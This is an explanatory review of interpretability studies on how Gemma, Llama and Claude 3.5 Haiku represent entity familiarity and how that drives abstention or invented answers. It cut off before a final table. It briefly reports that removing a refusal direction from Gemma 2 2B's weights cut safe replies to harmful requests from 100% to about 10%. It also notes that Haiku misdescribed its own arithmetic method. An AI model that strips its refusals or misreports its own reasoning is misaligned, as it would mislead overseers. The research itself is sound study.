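Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, identify the two top-ranked latents in Gemma 2 2B as latent 7957 at layer 13, for known entities, and latent 11898 at layer 15, for unknown ones. Ferrando and colleagues number the residual stream by the layer it enters, while the dictionary release numbers it by the layer it leaves, so their layer 15 is layer 14 in the release. Loading the SAE for the wrong layer would give an unrelated latent with the same number.

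As part of a re-test of whether the model uses these latents, Che and Li checked the separation on 800 entities from the test set. The known-entity latent had an AUROC of 0.874 and the unknown-entity latent 0.745, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The separation therefore holds for entities that were not used in the search, but with many errors, especially for the unknown-entity latent. Ferrando and colleagues write that some latents fire "almost exclusively" on one group in the training set, which seems too strong a description of these two.

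For all four entity types in Gemma 2 2B, the best separation scores rise through the early layers, peak around layer 9 of 26, and then level off. The best worst-case score across types also rises towards the middle layers, so the latents that work for every type tend to be there too. In Gemma 2 9B, the top known-entity and unknown-entity latents are at layers 22 and 21 of 42, about halfway through.

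Ferrando and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy, with specialised and less accurate latents in early layers and general ones in the middle. This fits the account of recall in which the early layers assemble a name and add information about the entity it refers to, since a model can hardly recognise a name before assembling it. But each layer has its own SAE, so a low score in an early layer could also mean that the SAE there splits the signal over several latents, none of which separates the groups well alone.

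The paper gives five pairs of examples. The known-entity latent fires on Michael Jordan, LeBron James, San Francisco, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". The unknown-entity latent fires on Michael Joordan, Wilson Brown, Anthon, *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine".

The altered titles are the most informative. *12 Angry Men* and *20 Angry Men* end in the same two words, contain only common words, and follow the same phrase ("I just watched the movie"). A latent that responded to the last word, or to talk about films, would respond the same way to both. For the latents to activate differently at "Men", information about the number must already have reached that token and combined with the rest of the title.

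The misspelt name is harder to interpret. Most people would read "Michael Joordan" as a typo and still know who was meant, but the unknown-entity latent fires. This suggests that the latent depends on how the name is written as well as on whether the model has facts about the likely person. But this is only one example, and Ferrando and colleagues presumably picked the pairs because they illustrate the effect well.

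Ferrando and colleagues also ran the two latents on 40 sentences written by a language model, to see whether they work on types of entity that the search didn't include. Half of the sentences mention real things, such as Dropbox, the Mona Lisa and Neuschwanstein Castle. The other half are mostly about invented ones, such as the Glibberthorn plant and an alloy called Quixium. The researchers conclude from the activations that the latents are highly general. The selection rule didn't guarantee this, since companies, paintings and plants had no influence on which latents were chosen. But many of the invented names are also oddly spelled, so a latent that responded to odd spelling could do well on them, though not on *20 Angry Men*, which is made of ordinary words.

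### New songs and a second model family

All the scores so far depend on labels that come from the model's own answers. Ferrando and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't need those labels. They collected the titles of 283 songs released after August 2024, which they give as the models' knowledge cutoff, and counted how often each latent fired:

| Share of new songs on which it fired | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
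|---|---|---|---|
| Latent for unknown entities | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| Latent for known entities | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |

The unknown-entity latent fired more often in every model, as Ferrando and colleagues had predicted. They added this test when they revised the paper. They had already described the two Gemma 2 2B latents in the first version, in November 2024, so they didn't choose those latents to fit the new songs.

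In both Gemma models, however, the unknown-entity latent missed almost half of the songs. Some of these misses may not be failures of the latent. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that the titles may overlap with the training data. A new song can easily share its title with an old one, and a model that sees only the title cannot tell which song is meant.

Both latents can be off for the same entity, so one being off doesn't imply that the other is on. In Gemma 2 2B the two percentages add up to 59%, which means neither latent fired on at least 41% of the songs. Neither fired on at least 23% of them in Gemma 2 9B, or at least 10% in Llama. Someone using these latents to predict whether a model recognises a name would need to check both, and would often get no signal from either.

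Ferrando and colleagues repeated the whole search on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using SAEs from a separate collection called Llama Scope. The best and most general latents were again in the middle layers, with the top ones at around layers 13 and 15 of 32. The signals are therefore unlikely to be a quirk of Gemma or of how Google DeepMind trained its SAEs. However, Llama's unknown-entity latent is less selective than Gemma's. It fires on 2.6% of FineWeb tokens, which is above the 2% limit, although that limit applies to the Pile and not to FineWeb.

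These SAEs were trained without labels for which entities a model knew. Ferrando and colleagues introduced that distinction when they sorted the entities, so they had to suspect that it mattered before they could find latents for it. They searched in base models, so the signals were present before any training to answer questions as an assistant or to decline them.

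## What the features do to recall and abstention in Gemma

A latent could separate known from unknown entities without affecting anything the model writes. To test this, Ferrando and colleagues changed the latents' activations while Gemma 2 was running. They recorded how often the model declined to answer, where its attention went, and whether it claimed to know an entity. They found the latents in the base model but tested abstention in the chat model because Google had trained it to decline questions it can't answer.

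### Steering the chat model

They rewrote their completion prompts as questions, such as "Where was born the player Leo Barnhorst?", and sampled 100 questions about unknown entities from the test set. While the model processed each question, they added one latent's direction, scaled by α, to the residual stream at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's message. They then searched the replies for stock phrases of abstention.

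Without steering, Gemma 2 2B declined some questions about each of the four entity types. Steering with the unknown-entity latent raised abstention to almost 100% for all four, while steering with the known-entity latent lowered it slightly. For example, the model normally declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it made up an answer when steered with the known-entity latent. Steering with the unknown-entity latent made it decline a question about a well-known basketball player.

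Ferrando and colleagues chose α on the validation set and used values from 400 to 550, about twice the norm (length) of the residual stream in those layers. If the added vector is at right angles to the original, the sum is √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.2 times as long as the original and points about 63 degrees away from it. Gemma rescales the vector before each attention and MLP block, so the information already stored at that token would then reach those blocks at about 45% of its usual strength.

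Adding any direction at this strength would have that side effect, so Ferrando and colleagues repeated the steering with ten random latents, at the same layer and strength, and used the average as a control. The control doesn't show what weaker steering would do, and α = 400 drives the unknown-entity latent far beyond its values on ordinary questions.

Their sample replies about Leo Barnhorst, whom Gemma 2 2B doesn't know, show how uneven the effect can be:

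| α | Gemma's reply |
|---|---|
| 0 | Says Barnhorst was born in Berlin |
| 100 | Says Barnhorst was born in Germany |
| 200 and 300 | Says it has no access to real-time information |
| 400 | Says it couldn't find a player with that name |
| 500 | Calls Barnhorst a professional soccer player |
| 600 | Says it can't give details of the birthplace |
| 800 to 1000 | Garbled opening, then calls "Leo Barnhart" a soccer player |

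The model doesn't abstain at 500, although 500 is within the range used in the main experiment. This is only one question, but it suggests that stronger steering doesn't always make the model more likely to decline.

Che and Li repeated the experiment in 2026 with 400 questions and α = 400. When they detected abstention by searching for stock phrases, as in the original study, it rose from 32.5% to 92.3%. They also had a language model classify each reply, after checking its labels against human ones, and by this measure abstention rose from 33% to 79%. The classifier counted a reply as an answer if it gave one, even alongside an apology, which may explain part of the difference. The effect is still large and is similar across entity types, ranging from 42 percentage points for songs to 52 for films.

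Steering also increased every kind of abstention that Gemma already used, so the direction does more than promote a single stock apology. Replies that expressed uncertainty rose from 52 to 116, those that rejected the entity or the premise from 43 to 105, and those that claimed inability from 29 to 79.

### Removing the direction from the weights

Ferrando and colleagues also tried the opposite intervention, in which they stopped the model from writing in the unknown-entity direction at all. Attention heads, MLP layers and the initial token embeddings all write to the residual stream through matrices. From each row of each matrix, the researchers subtracted the part that is parallel to the direction *d*:

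$$W_{\text{out}}^{\text{new}} = W_{\text{out}} - W_{\text{out}}\,d^{\mathsf{T}}d$$

Here *d* is a row vector of length 1. Suppose *d* is (0.6, 0.8) and one row of the matrix is (3, 2). The row's component along *d* is 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4, so the new row is (3, 2) − 3.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.96, −0.72). This is at right angles to *d*, since 0.96 × 0.6 − 0.72 × 0.8 = 0. This method, called weight orthogonalisation, changes the weights permanently, so there is no need to intervene while the model runs.

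The edited model declined far fewer of the questions about unknown entities, which suggests that Gemma's ordinary abstentions depend on the direction. Steering shows only that a large push along the direction can cause abstention.

However, the edit removes the direction at every layer and every token, including those in the model's reply. It also removes part of any other feature whose direction overlaps with *d*. The ten random latents were a control for steering, so they don't show how much removing an arbitrary direction would reduce abstention. Removing a random direction would probably change little, since Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, but that is a guess.

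### From the latent to the missing attribute

To find out how a signal at the name could affect an answer the model produces several tokens later, Ferrando and colleagues looked at the attribute-extraction heads, which copy facts from the name to the answer position. Two of these heads in Gemma 2 2B, head 5 in layer 18 (L18H5) and head 3 in layer 20 (L20H3), matter for all four entity types. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, the words L18H5 promotes most include "Clippers" and "Raptors", and those for L20H3 include "NBA" and "basketball". For the song "Boombastic", both heads promote "reggae" and "Jamaican".

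Both heads attend more to the last token of a name when the model knows the entity. This difference alone doesn't show that the latents control attention, since the heads might attend less to unknown entities because those tokens contain no facts to match. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-entity direction to the last token of a *known* name, attention to that token fell, even though the model had many earlier layers in which to add facts there. Adding the known-entity direction to an unknown name raised attention. They compared these changes with the effects of a random vector of equal size and of a random latent.

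They propose that the latents act through the keys. If *q* is a head's query at the answer position and $k_n$ is the key at the name's last token *n*, the weight that the head gives the name is, leaving out some scaling,

$$w_n = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_n}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j}}, \qquad k_n = W_K x_n$$

Steering changes $x_n$ to $x_n + \alpha d$, which changes the match score by $\alpha\, q\cdot W_K d$. If this number is negative, the head attends less to the name. The proposed path for a question about Kawhi Leonard's team would run as follows:

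1. The early layers combine the pieces of the name at its last token and add facts about Leonard.
2. Around layers 13 to 15, the known-entity direction is present at that token.
3. In layers 18 and 20, this direction makes the token's key a better match for the query at the answer position.
4. The heads give the token a large weight and copy "Clippers" or "Raptors" to the answer position.

The unknown-entity direction makes the name's key a worse match in the third step. Suppose the name's token has a score of 2 and three other tokens have a score of 0. The name then gets a weight of e² / (e² + 3) ≈ 0.71. If the unknown-entity direction lowers the name's score to 0, its weight falls to 0.25, and the head copies only about a third as much from the name. The signal for the team may then be too weak at the answer position for the model to output the team.

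The experiments support the link between the latents and attention, but they don't test every step. Steering changes everything that later layers compute at the name's token, so the effect could pass through intermediate layers before it reaches the keys. It could also reach the query if an earlier head carries the change to the answer position. Ferrando and colleagues measured attention but didn't test whether the right team became a less likely answer.

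For each model, they also ran statistical tests on 100 prompts, comparing the top latents with ten random ones at a lower strength (α = 100 for Gemma and 20 for Llama). The table gives the number of comparisons in which the effect on attention was significantly larger than for the random latent:

| Model | Known-entity latent raises attention | Unknown-entity latent lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
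| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The top unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 9B has little effect on attention, although the second-ranked one passed 9 of 10 tests. The ranking measures how well a latent separates known from unknown entities, so the top-ranked latent does not necessarily have the largest effect.

Reduced attention could explain why the model fails to retrieve a fact, but it can't fully explain abstention. A base model that fails to retrieve a fact usually guesses, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with "pickleball" when run without the chat format. The chat model must have some mechanism that produces an apology in response to the missing fact or to the unknown-entity signal itself.

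The steering experiment may have affected that later step directly, because Ferrando and colleagues also steered the tokens that close the user's message. On a new set of 400 questions, Che and Li raised the unknown-entity latent to a similar level but only at the last token of the name, and abstention rose by 12 percentage points, from 37% to 49%. It rose by 46 points when they also steered the closing tokens. Most of the effect therefore seems to depend on the closing tokens.

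Other evidence suggests that these closing tokens are important. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B using one dictionary trained on both. Of the latents specific to the chat model, 40% fired mainly on the tokens that mark turns in a conversation.

### Asking the model directly

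Declining a question is an indirect sign that the model doesn't recognise a name. Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model directly, with prompts of the form "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no." They then subtracted the logit for "No" from the logit for "Yes". Logits are the model's raw scores before they are converted to probabilities, and a difference of 1 means that "Yes" is about 2.7 times as likely as "No".

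The unknown-entity latent lowered this difference for known entities, and the known-entity latent raised it for unknown ones. A random latent at the same strength served as a control, and the paper describes the effect as slight. Gemma 2 9B showed a similar pattern.

Steering had little room to change the answer for unknown entities, because Gemma already favored "Yes" without it. So the model can have an internal signal that separates unfamiliar names from familiar ones and still answer that it knows an unfamiliar one. The link between this signal and abstention seems much weaker when the model is asked directly what it knows.

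### From the base model to the chat model

The unknown-entity latent comes from the base model but strongly affects abstention in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning reuses an existing mechanism. On this view, the base model already has a signal for unfamiliar names, perhaps because it helps regulate recall, and chat training connects that signal to declining to answer.

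It isn't surprising that the latent still works in the chat model. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* had already reported in 2024 that SAEs trained on a base model could usually reconstruct the matching chat model's vectors, though not for the first-generation Gemma 2B. Steering shows only that the chat model responds to the direction. To show that chat training created this response, researchers would need to apply the same steering to the base model, in the same chat format, and find a weaker effect.

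Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, provide more direct support for reuse, though they studied refusals of harmful requests rather than abstention. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, they picked the 64 base-model latents that responded most strongly to harmful instructions and combined them into one direction. Removing this direction reduced the share of safe replies from 100% to about 10%. They then picked 64 latents in the same way using the base model instead. The two sets shared only five latents, and removing the second direction reduced the safe share only to about 70%. Fine-tuning had apparently changed which inputs make existing latents fire.

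However, a dictionary trained only on the base model can't contain a latent for something that exists only in the chat model. Minder and colleagues used a shared dictionary, which can contain such latents, and the chat-specific ones they found include some for the limits of the model's knowledge and for false statements by the user. Fine-tuning may therefore add new features for abstention as well as reusing old ones. Their method can't confirm this, because it doesn't distinguish a new latent from an old one that now fires in different places.

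Abstention in the chat model seems most likely to combine what the base model already had with what chat training added. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) found that the truthfulness direction is very similar in base and chat models and can steer both, while the refusal direction differs between them and transfers poorly. This would be consistent with chat training keeping the model's information about what is true or familiar and changing how the model uses it.

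*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four chat models with questions about real and invented Polish people and places. A probe on each model's internal vectors could tell real from invented entities with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but only Gemma 4 12B ever declined a question. Bielik 11B, Qwen3 14B and PLLuM 12B each gave 1,600 answers without declining once. An internal familiarity signal therefore isn't enough to produce abstention, and something else, probably training, has to connect the two.

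### Other latents and other models

Ferrando and colleagues found weaker effects on abstention in the two larger models. Gemma 2 9B otherwise showed the same pattern as the 2B model. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B already declined many questions about unknown entities, which left little room for an increase, so they also tested the model on known entities. The unknown-entity latent raised abstention and removing its direction lowered abstention, but the known-entity latent did not reduce it.

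Some directions that detect unfamiliar names don't affect abstention. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, studied a different latent in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, at layer 22. It fired on 88% of questions about invented entities and on none about real ones, but amplifying it by up to 50 times didn't change how often the model refused. They also built a direction from the average difference between the two groups of questions. It separated the groups perfectly, but adding it made the model fabricate more answers.

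Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, found a latent in Qwen3.6-27B that separates known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.81. Steering with it had no effect on refusal calibration. Measuring calibration is a stricter test than counting abstentions, because a model that declines every question abstains more often but is no better at choosing which ones to decline.

The effect extends to a newer Gemma model and another language. Brzezinka steered Gemma 4 12B on Polish questions about 42 well-known, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes. The steering direction was the average difference between the model's vectors for well-known athletes and for the other two groups, and did not come from an SAE. Pushing towards "unfamiliar" raised abstention on well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing towards "familiar" lowered abstention on obscure and invented athletes from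 73% to zero, and the model fluently made up biographies instead.

Brzezinka used much smaller pushes than the Gemma 2 experiments did, but applied them at every token. Reaching 100% abstention took a push of about 39% of the residual stream's norm, and reaching zero took 13%. Three random directions of equal size never made the model decline, but this control is weak. At the higher strength, they turned all of the model's output into gibberish, so the test can't show whether it would otherwise have declined. Brzezinka also built the direction from the same athletes used in the test. In a separate check, the direction still distinguished familiar from unfamiliar athletes who had been held out, but that check didn't test steering.

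## The default "can't answer" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The Gemma experiments show that familiarity signals can affect abstention, but not how an unfamiliar name leads a chat model to apologise. Lindsey and colleagues traced some of the steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that the features that produce the apology seem to be on by default in a chat. The model answers a question when features that respond to people and things it recognises turn these default features off.

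### What an attribution graph shows and leaves out

An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that led a model to produce one token in reply to one prompt. To draw it, researchers build a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLP layers. The transcoder learns to predict the MLP layers' output using only a few active features at a time, whereas an SAE learns to reproduce its own input. Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features. Each one reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output at that layer and every later one.

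The features are the nodes of the graph. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define the edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* as

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight of the connection on that prompt. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature fires if the total exceeds its threshold. A negative edge means the source inhibits the target.

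Researchers copy the replacement model's attention weights from the real model and hold them fixed, so a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. This is a serious gap here because the route that Ferrando and colleagues propose in Gemma runs through attention. A graph of Haiku couldn't show that route even if Haiku had it.

The graph also represents the transcoder's errors as error nodes, which feed into other nodes but have no inputs or interpretation. Researchers then prune the graph, typically removing about nine in ten nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%, and group similar features by hand. In a later review of the method, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs "execution traces" because each one covers a single prompt and not a general algorithm.

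Graphs normally leave out inactive features too, which is a problem if a model answers a question *because* a feature is inactive. Ameisen and colleagues got around this by comparing prompts about known and unknown entities and looking at features active on at least one prompt in each pair. Like Ferrando and colleagues, they therefore had to start from the distinction between known and unknown entities.

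Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from those successes. The circuit below comes from four prompts, so it is good evidence that such a mechanism exists in Haiku but weak evidence of how often the model uses it.

### Two questions about sport

The researchers asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays and which sport Michael Jordan plays, each time requesting a one-word answer. The table compares the main groups of features. Each percentage is relative to the prompt on which that group was more active:

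| Feature group | Batkin | Jordan |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | Promotes names of sports | Promotes names of sports |
| Chat format | Promotes "can't answer" | Promotes "can't answer" |
| Unfamiliar name | 100% | 10% or less |
| Known answer | 28% | 100% |
| Can't answer | 100% | 10% or less |
| Most likely first word | "I", starting an apology (99.7%) | "Basketball" (99.9%) |

The "can't answer" features fire when the assistant questions the premise of a request or reports that it lacks information. They get some of their input from features that fire on almost any prompt in the chat format, so Lindsey and colleagues think the "can't answer" features are on by default.

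The unfamiliar-name features add to this. They receive input from the tokens of "Michael Batkin" and from a feature for first names, so they also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears. In the Batkin prompt, nothing suppresses either group enough to stop the apology. The word "sport" still pushes the model towards naming a sport, but too weakly for it to name one.

When the prompt names Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate a group that Lindsey and colleagues call "known answer" and "known entity" features. These inhibit the unfamiliar-name features and the "can't answer" features. The Jordan features also inhibit the "can't answer" features directly. With the apology suppressed, a general push towards naming a sport and a separate path from Jordan to basketball together produce "Basketball".

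Some invented numbers show how the default works. Let *K* be the activation of the known-answer features, *U* that of the unfamiliar-name features and *C* that of the "can't answer" features. Suppose that any name adds 2 to *U*, and that the chat format adds 3 to *C*:

$$U = \max(0,\ 2 - K)$$

$$C = \max(0,\ 3 + U - 2K)$$

For a stranger, *K* is 0, so *U* is 2, *C* is 5, and the model declines to answer. For a famous person, *K* might be 4, which reduces both *U* and *C* to 0. If the model recognises a name only slightly, *K* might be 1.5. *U* and *C* are then both 0.5, so in a circuit like this, weak recognition can remove most of the default.

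The circuit may also explain why Haiku answered "pickleball" when the researchers ran it without the chat format. The chat-format features would be off, so the "can't answer" features would lose one of their main inputs. This fits the idea that chat training connects an existing familiarity signal to abstention. The transcoder could pick up features created by chat training because Ameisen and colleagues trained it on a mix of pretraining and fine-tuning data.

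The group names are less certain than the table suggests. The unfamiliar-name features fire consistently on last names, but Lindsey and colleagues call them "unknown name" features because of their role in the circuit. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a label like "unknown entity" probably covers several features that do different jobs.

### Pushing the circuit in both directions

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its predictions on Haiku itself. They set one group of features at a time to a multiple of a baseline activation and recorded the most likely first words of the reply. These are the results that Lindsey and colleagues give:

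| Question | Group changed | Strength | Most likely first words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | Known answer | +5× | Chess 51%, Tennis 14% |
| Batkin | Can't answer | −10× | Chess 39%, Tennis 11.5% |
| Batkin | Unfamiliar name | −20× | Chess 88%, Soccer 2% |
| Jordan | Can't answer | +20× | "I", starting an apology, 54%; Basketball 34% |
| Jordan | Known answer | −20× | A token leading to "Hypothetical", "Playoffs" or "Underspecified", 91% |
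| Jordan | Unfamiliar name | +20× | Basketball 99% |

All three interventions on the Batkin question made Haiku guess a sport, usually chess. This is strong evidence that part of the circuit holds back a guess.

It was harder to make Haiku decline the Jordan question. Activating the "can't answer" features directly made an apology the most likely reply, though "Basketball" still had a probability of about one third. Inhibiting the known-answer features produced odd single words instead of the default apology it should have released. "Hypothetical" and "Underspecified" might express uncertainty, but "Playoffs" doesn't.

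Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku decline. It still answered "Basketball", and stronger steering broke the model before producing a refusal. The "can't answer" features stayed at about 8% of their level in response to the Batkin question, so the signal apparently never reached them. The Jordan and known-answer features may still have been inhibiting them.

In Gemma, by contrast, steering with the unknown-entity latent raised abstention, though Che and Li got most of the effect from the tokens that end the user's message. Haiku's unfamiliar-name features fire on the name, which may explain the difference, but this is only a guess because the models, features and methods all differ.

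The strengths in the table are far beyond those in normal use. A transcoder feature's activation can't fall below zero, so setting a group to −20 times its baseline not only turns it off but also pushes the residual stream a long way in the opposite direction. Lindsey and colleagues take the need for such strong interventions as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism.

Two details of the method also weaken the evidence. Ameisen and colleagues write that they typically tried an intervention at several layers and used the layer with the largest effect, which favours positive results. The published results for these prompts also lack the random-feature control used in the Gemma studies. A random push 20 times the normal size might also change a one-word answer, although it probably wouldn't make the model name a sport so reliably.

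### Karpathy and Batson

The interventions show that activating the known-answer features can produce a false answer. Lindsey and colleagues also looked at a false answer that Haiku gave without intervention. They asked it to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write.

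*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* also reports Haiku's response to the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the paper. Haiku declined to answer, adding that Batson might be a researcher or author. None of the known-answer features were active. The chat format and two features for unfamiliar names promoted the "can't answer" features, as they had for Batkin.

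With the known-answer features activated at 5 times the baseline, Haiku described Batson as a researcher who had written several papers but still declined to give a title. At 15 times, it called Batson an American author and made up a book called "The Batson Principle", about ethical decision-making in business.

The Karpathy prompt activated several of the known-answer and known-entity features from the Jordan prompt without any intervention, though much more weakly. These features inhibited the unfamiliar-name and "can't answer" features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore suggest that Haiku recognised the name, which turned off the default, and then made a plausible guess based on Karpathy's field.

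To test this, they inhibited the known-answer features on the Karpathy prompt. At −5 times the baseline, the two groups that promote abstention rose to 63% and 32% of their reference levels, and at −10 times to 80% and 57%. Haiku eventually declined to name a paper without more context. But in the same reply it described Karpathy as the author of many influential papers on deep learning, so the intervention changed whether Haiku answered without removing its information about him.

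In one of the other replies, Haiku named the ImageNet paper, then corrected itself, explaining that other people were its main authors. It then named "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", which Karpathy did co-write. Haiku could recall a real Karpathy paper, at least once it had begun to answer, so the original error may have been a failure to retrieve the right title first rather than a complete lack of the fact.

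Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes such errors as a "misfire" that can happen when Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person. That is too strong for Karpathy, since Haiku had at least learned his field. A better description is that Haiku had learned enough about him to turn off its "can't answer" default but didn't reliably produce the fact in the question.

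The activation levels also don't fit a simple rule that Haiku answers when known-answer activity is high enough. Haiku declined to answer about Batkin with the known-answer group at 28% of its Jordan level, but answered about Karpathy with none of the three groups above 16%. The two sets of figures may use different scales. If they use the same one, something else must also have suppressed the apology for Karpathy. This could have been features specific to Karpathy, as the Jordan features did for Jordan.

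### The gate responds to the entity

Whether Haiku should answer depends on both the entity and the relation. A model might be able to recall where Karpathy studied but not the title of any of his papers. To abstain correctly, it would need a signal that can differ between these two questions, written *K*(*e*, *r*) for entity *e* and relation *r*.

The circuit seems closer to *K*(*e*). In the Jordan graph, the known-answer features get their input from features for Michael Jordan. Likewise, no term in the invented equations above depends on what the user asks, so with *K* at 1.5, *C* is 0.5 for every question about the person, including questions the model can't answer.

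We would expect such a gate to produce the Karpathy error, but the error doesn't prove that the gate ignores the relation. Lindsey and colleagues describe the known-answer features as active when the assistant gets questions about things it probably knows, so some of them may respond to the question as a whole. A direct test would compare how active these features are on questions about Karpathy that Haiku can answer and on ones it can't. The study doesn't include this comparison.

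Some features in the circuit match parts of a triple:

- The sport features match the relation, "plays".
- The Michael Jordan features match the subject.
- The features that promote the word "basketball" match the object.

The features that control whether Haiku answers don't match anything in a relation scheme:

- The chat-format features track the kind of text the model is processing.
- The unfamiliar-name features track whether the model fails to recognise a name.
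- The known-answer and known-entity features track whether the model is likely to know about the person or thing in the question.
- The "can't answer" features track whether the assistant is about to decline or correct the user.

If a researcher labelled the Batkin graph using only a relation scheme, the labels would show a relation without a subject or object and would not explain the apology.

### Self-knowledge or a guess from the name

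The introduction to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes "primitive 'metacognitive' circuits" that let the model know the extent of its own knowledge. Lindsey and colleagues are more cautious in the closing discussion, where they write that the circuit can tell familiar entities from unfamiliar ones, but that it's unclear whether it involves any deeper awareness. The model may simply be using the entity in the question to guess what it's likely to know.

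The Karpathy error favours the second reading. If the known-answer features tracked whether Haiku could retrieve a correct title, they should have been off when the first title it produced was wrong. A guess based on the name would lead to this mistake, because a model's training data usually mentions some of a well-known researcher's papers. Such a guess would still be useful, since models have generally learned more about famous people than about obscure ones.

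The same study gives another reason to doubt Haiku's descriptions of its own workings. After Haiku added 36 and 59, the researchers asked how it had got 95. Haiku described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. The attribution graph instead showed two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to do arithmetic and to explain it through different processes. The same could be true of knowledge, so when Haiku apologizes for having no record of Michael Batkin, it may not have searched for one.

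## Why familiarity alone does not predict false answers

Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised Andrej Karpathy's name and still credited him with the wrong paper. Recognising an entity is different from recalling a particular fact about it, so there are four possible cases:

| | Model can recall the fact | Model can't recall the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar entity | Right answer (Michael Jordan's sport) | Abstention, or a false answer (Karpathy's paper) |
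| Unfamiliar entity | Rare, and mostly a guess that happens to be right | Abstention (Michael Batkin's sport), or an invented answer |

A familiarity signal can distinguish the top row from the bottom row. But false answers come from the right-hand column of both rows, so how well familiarity predicts them depends on which questions a study includes.

Suppose a model is asked two questions about each of four people. It recognises two of them and answers one question about each correctly. It doesn't recognise the other two and answers both questions about each of them wrongly, so it gives two right answers and six wrong ones in total. AUROC is the share of right-wrong pairs in which the signal is higher for the right answer, with ties counting as half. Familiarity is higher for the right answer in the 8 pairs where the wrong answer is about a stranger, and tied in the 4 where it is about a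 familiar person. Its AUROC is therefore (8 + 2) / 12 ≈ 0.83 across all four people, but only 0.5, or chance, among the two familiar ones.

### Stored facts that don't come out

The columns are also less clear-cut than they look, because a model can store a fact but fail to produce it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it without the passage, including two that asked about it in reverse.

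GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33% when they had to answer without reasoning first. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly. When models like these can't recall a fact, it is seldom because they haven't encoded it.

One of the paper's examples is the Boardwalk, the club where Oasis played its first gig. A model may be able to name the club when asked about Oasis, but not the band when asked about the club. Both questions are about the same triple but name different entities, so a familiarity signal would respond to Oasis in the first and to the Boardwalk in the second.

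### False answers that draw on the name

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides false answers by how much they depend on the subject of the question. Associated hallucinations draw on what the model has learned about the subject, while unassociated hallucinations depend little on the subject.

If a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", for example, it is probably using a real link between Obama and the city where he built his career. If it says that an unknown Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it has no such link to use. (The paper contrasts the Obama error with a supposedly correct completion, that he studied in Chicago. He taught there but studied elsewhere, which shows how easily an association can pass for a fact.)

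Cheang and colleagues asked the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to complete 12,293 sentences about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. They avoided relations such as citizenship, which a model can often infer from a name, because lucky guesses would have filled the bottom-left cell of the table.

To sort the wrong answers, they ran each prompt again with attention to the subject's tokens blocked, and compared the model's predictions before and after. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original distribution *P* and the new distribution *Q*:

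$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

The divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing. Suppose a model gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.8 and all other answers a combined 0.2. If blocking attention swaps these two numbers, the divergence is about 0.19 (using natural logarithms). If "Chicago" only drops to 0.7, the divergence is about 0.007.

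Wrong answers counted as associated if their divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors, so about one error in six was associated. This threshold is demanding because many correct answers must also fall below it. Some "unassociated" errors therefore probably depend on the subject about as much as an ordinary correct answer does.

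Cheang and colleagues then tested how well several detectors could tell each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama:

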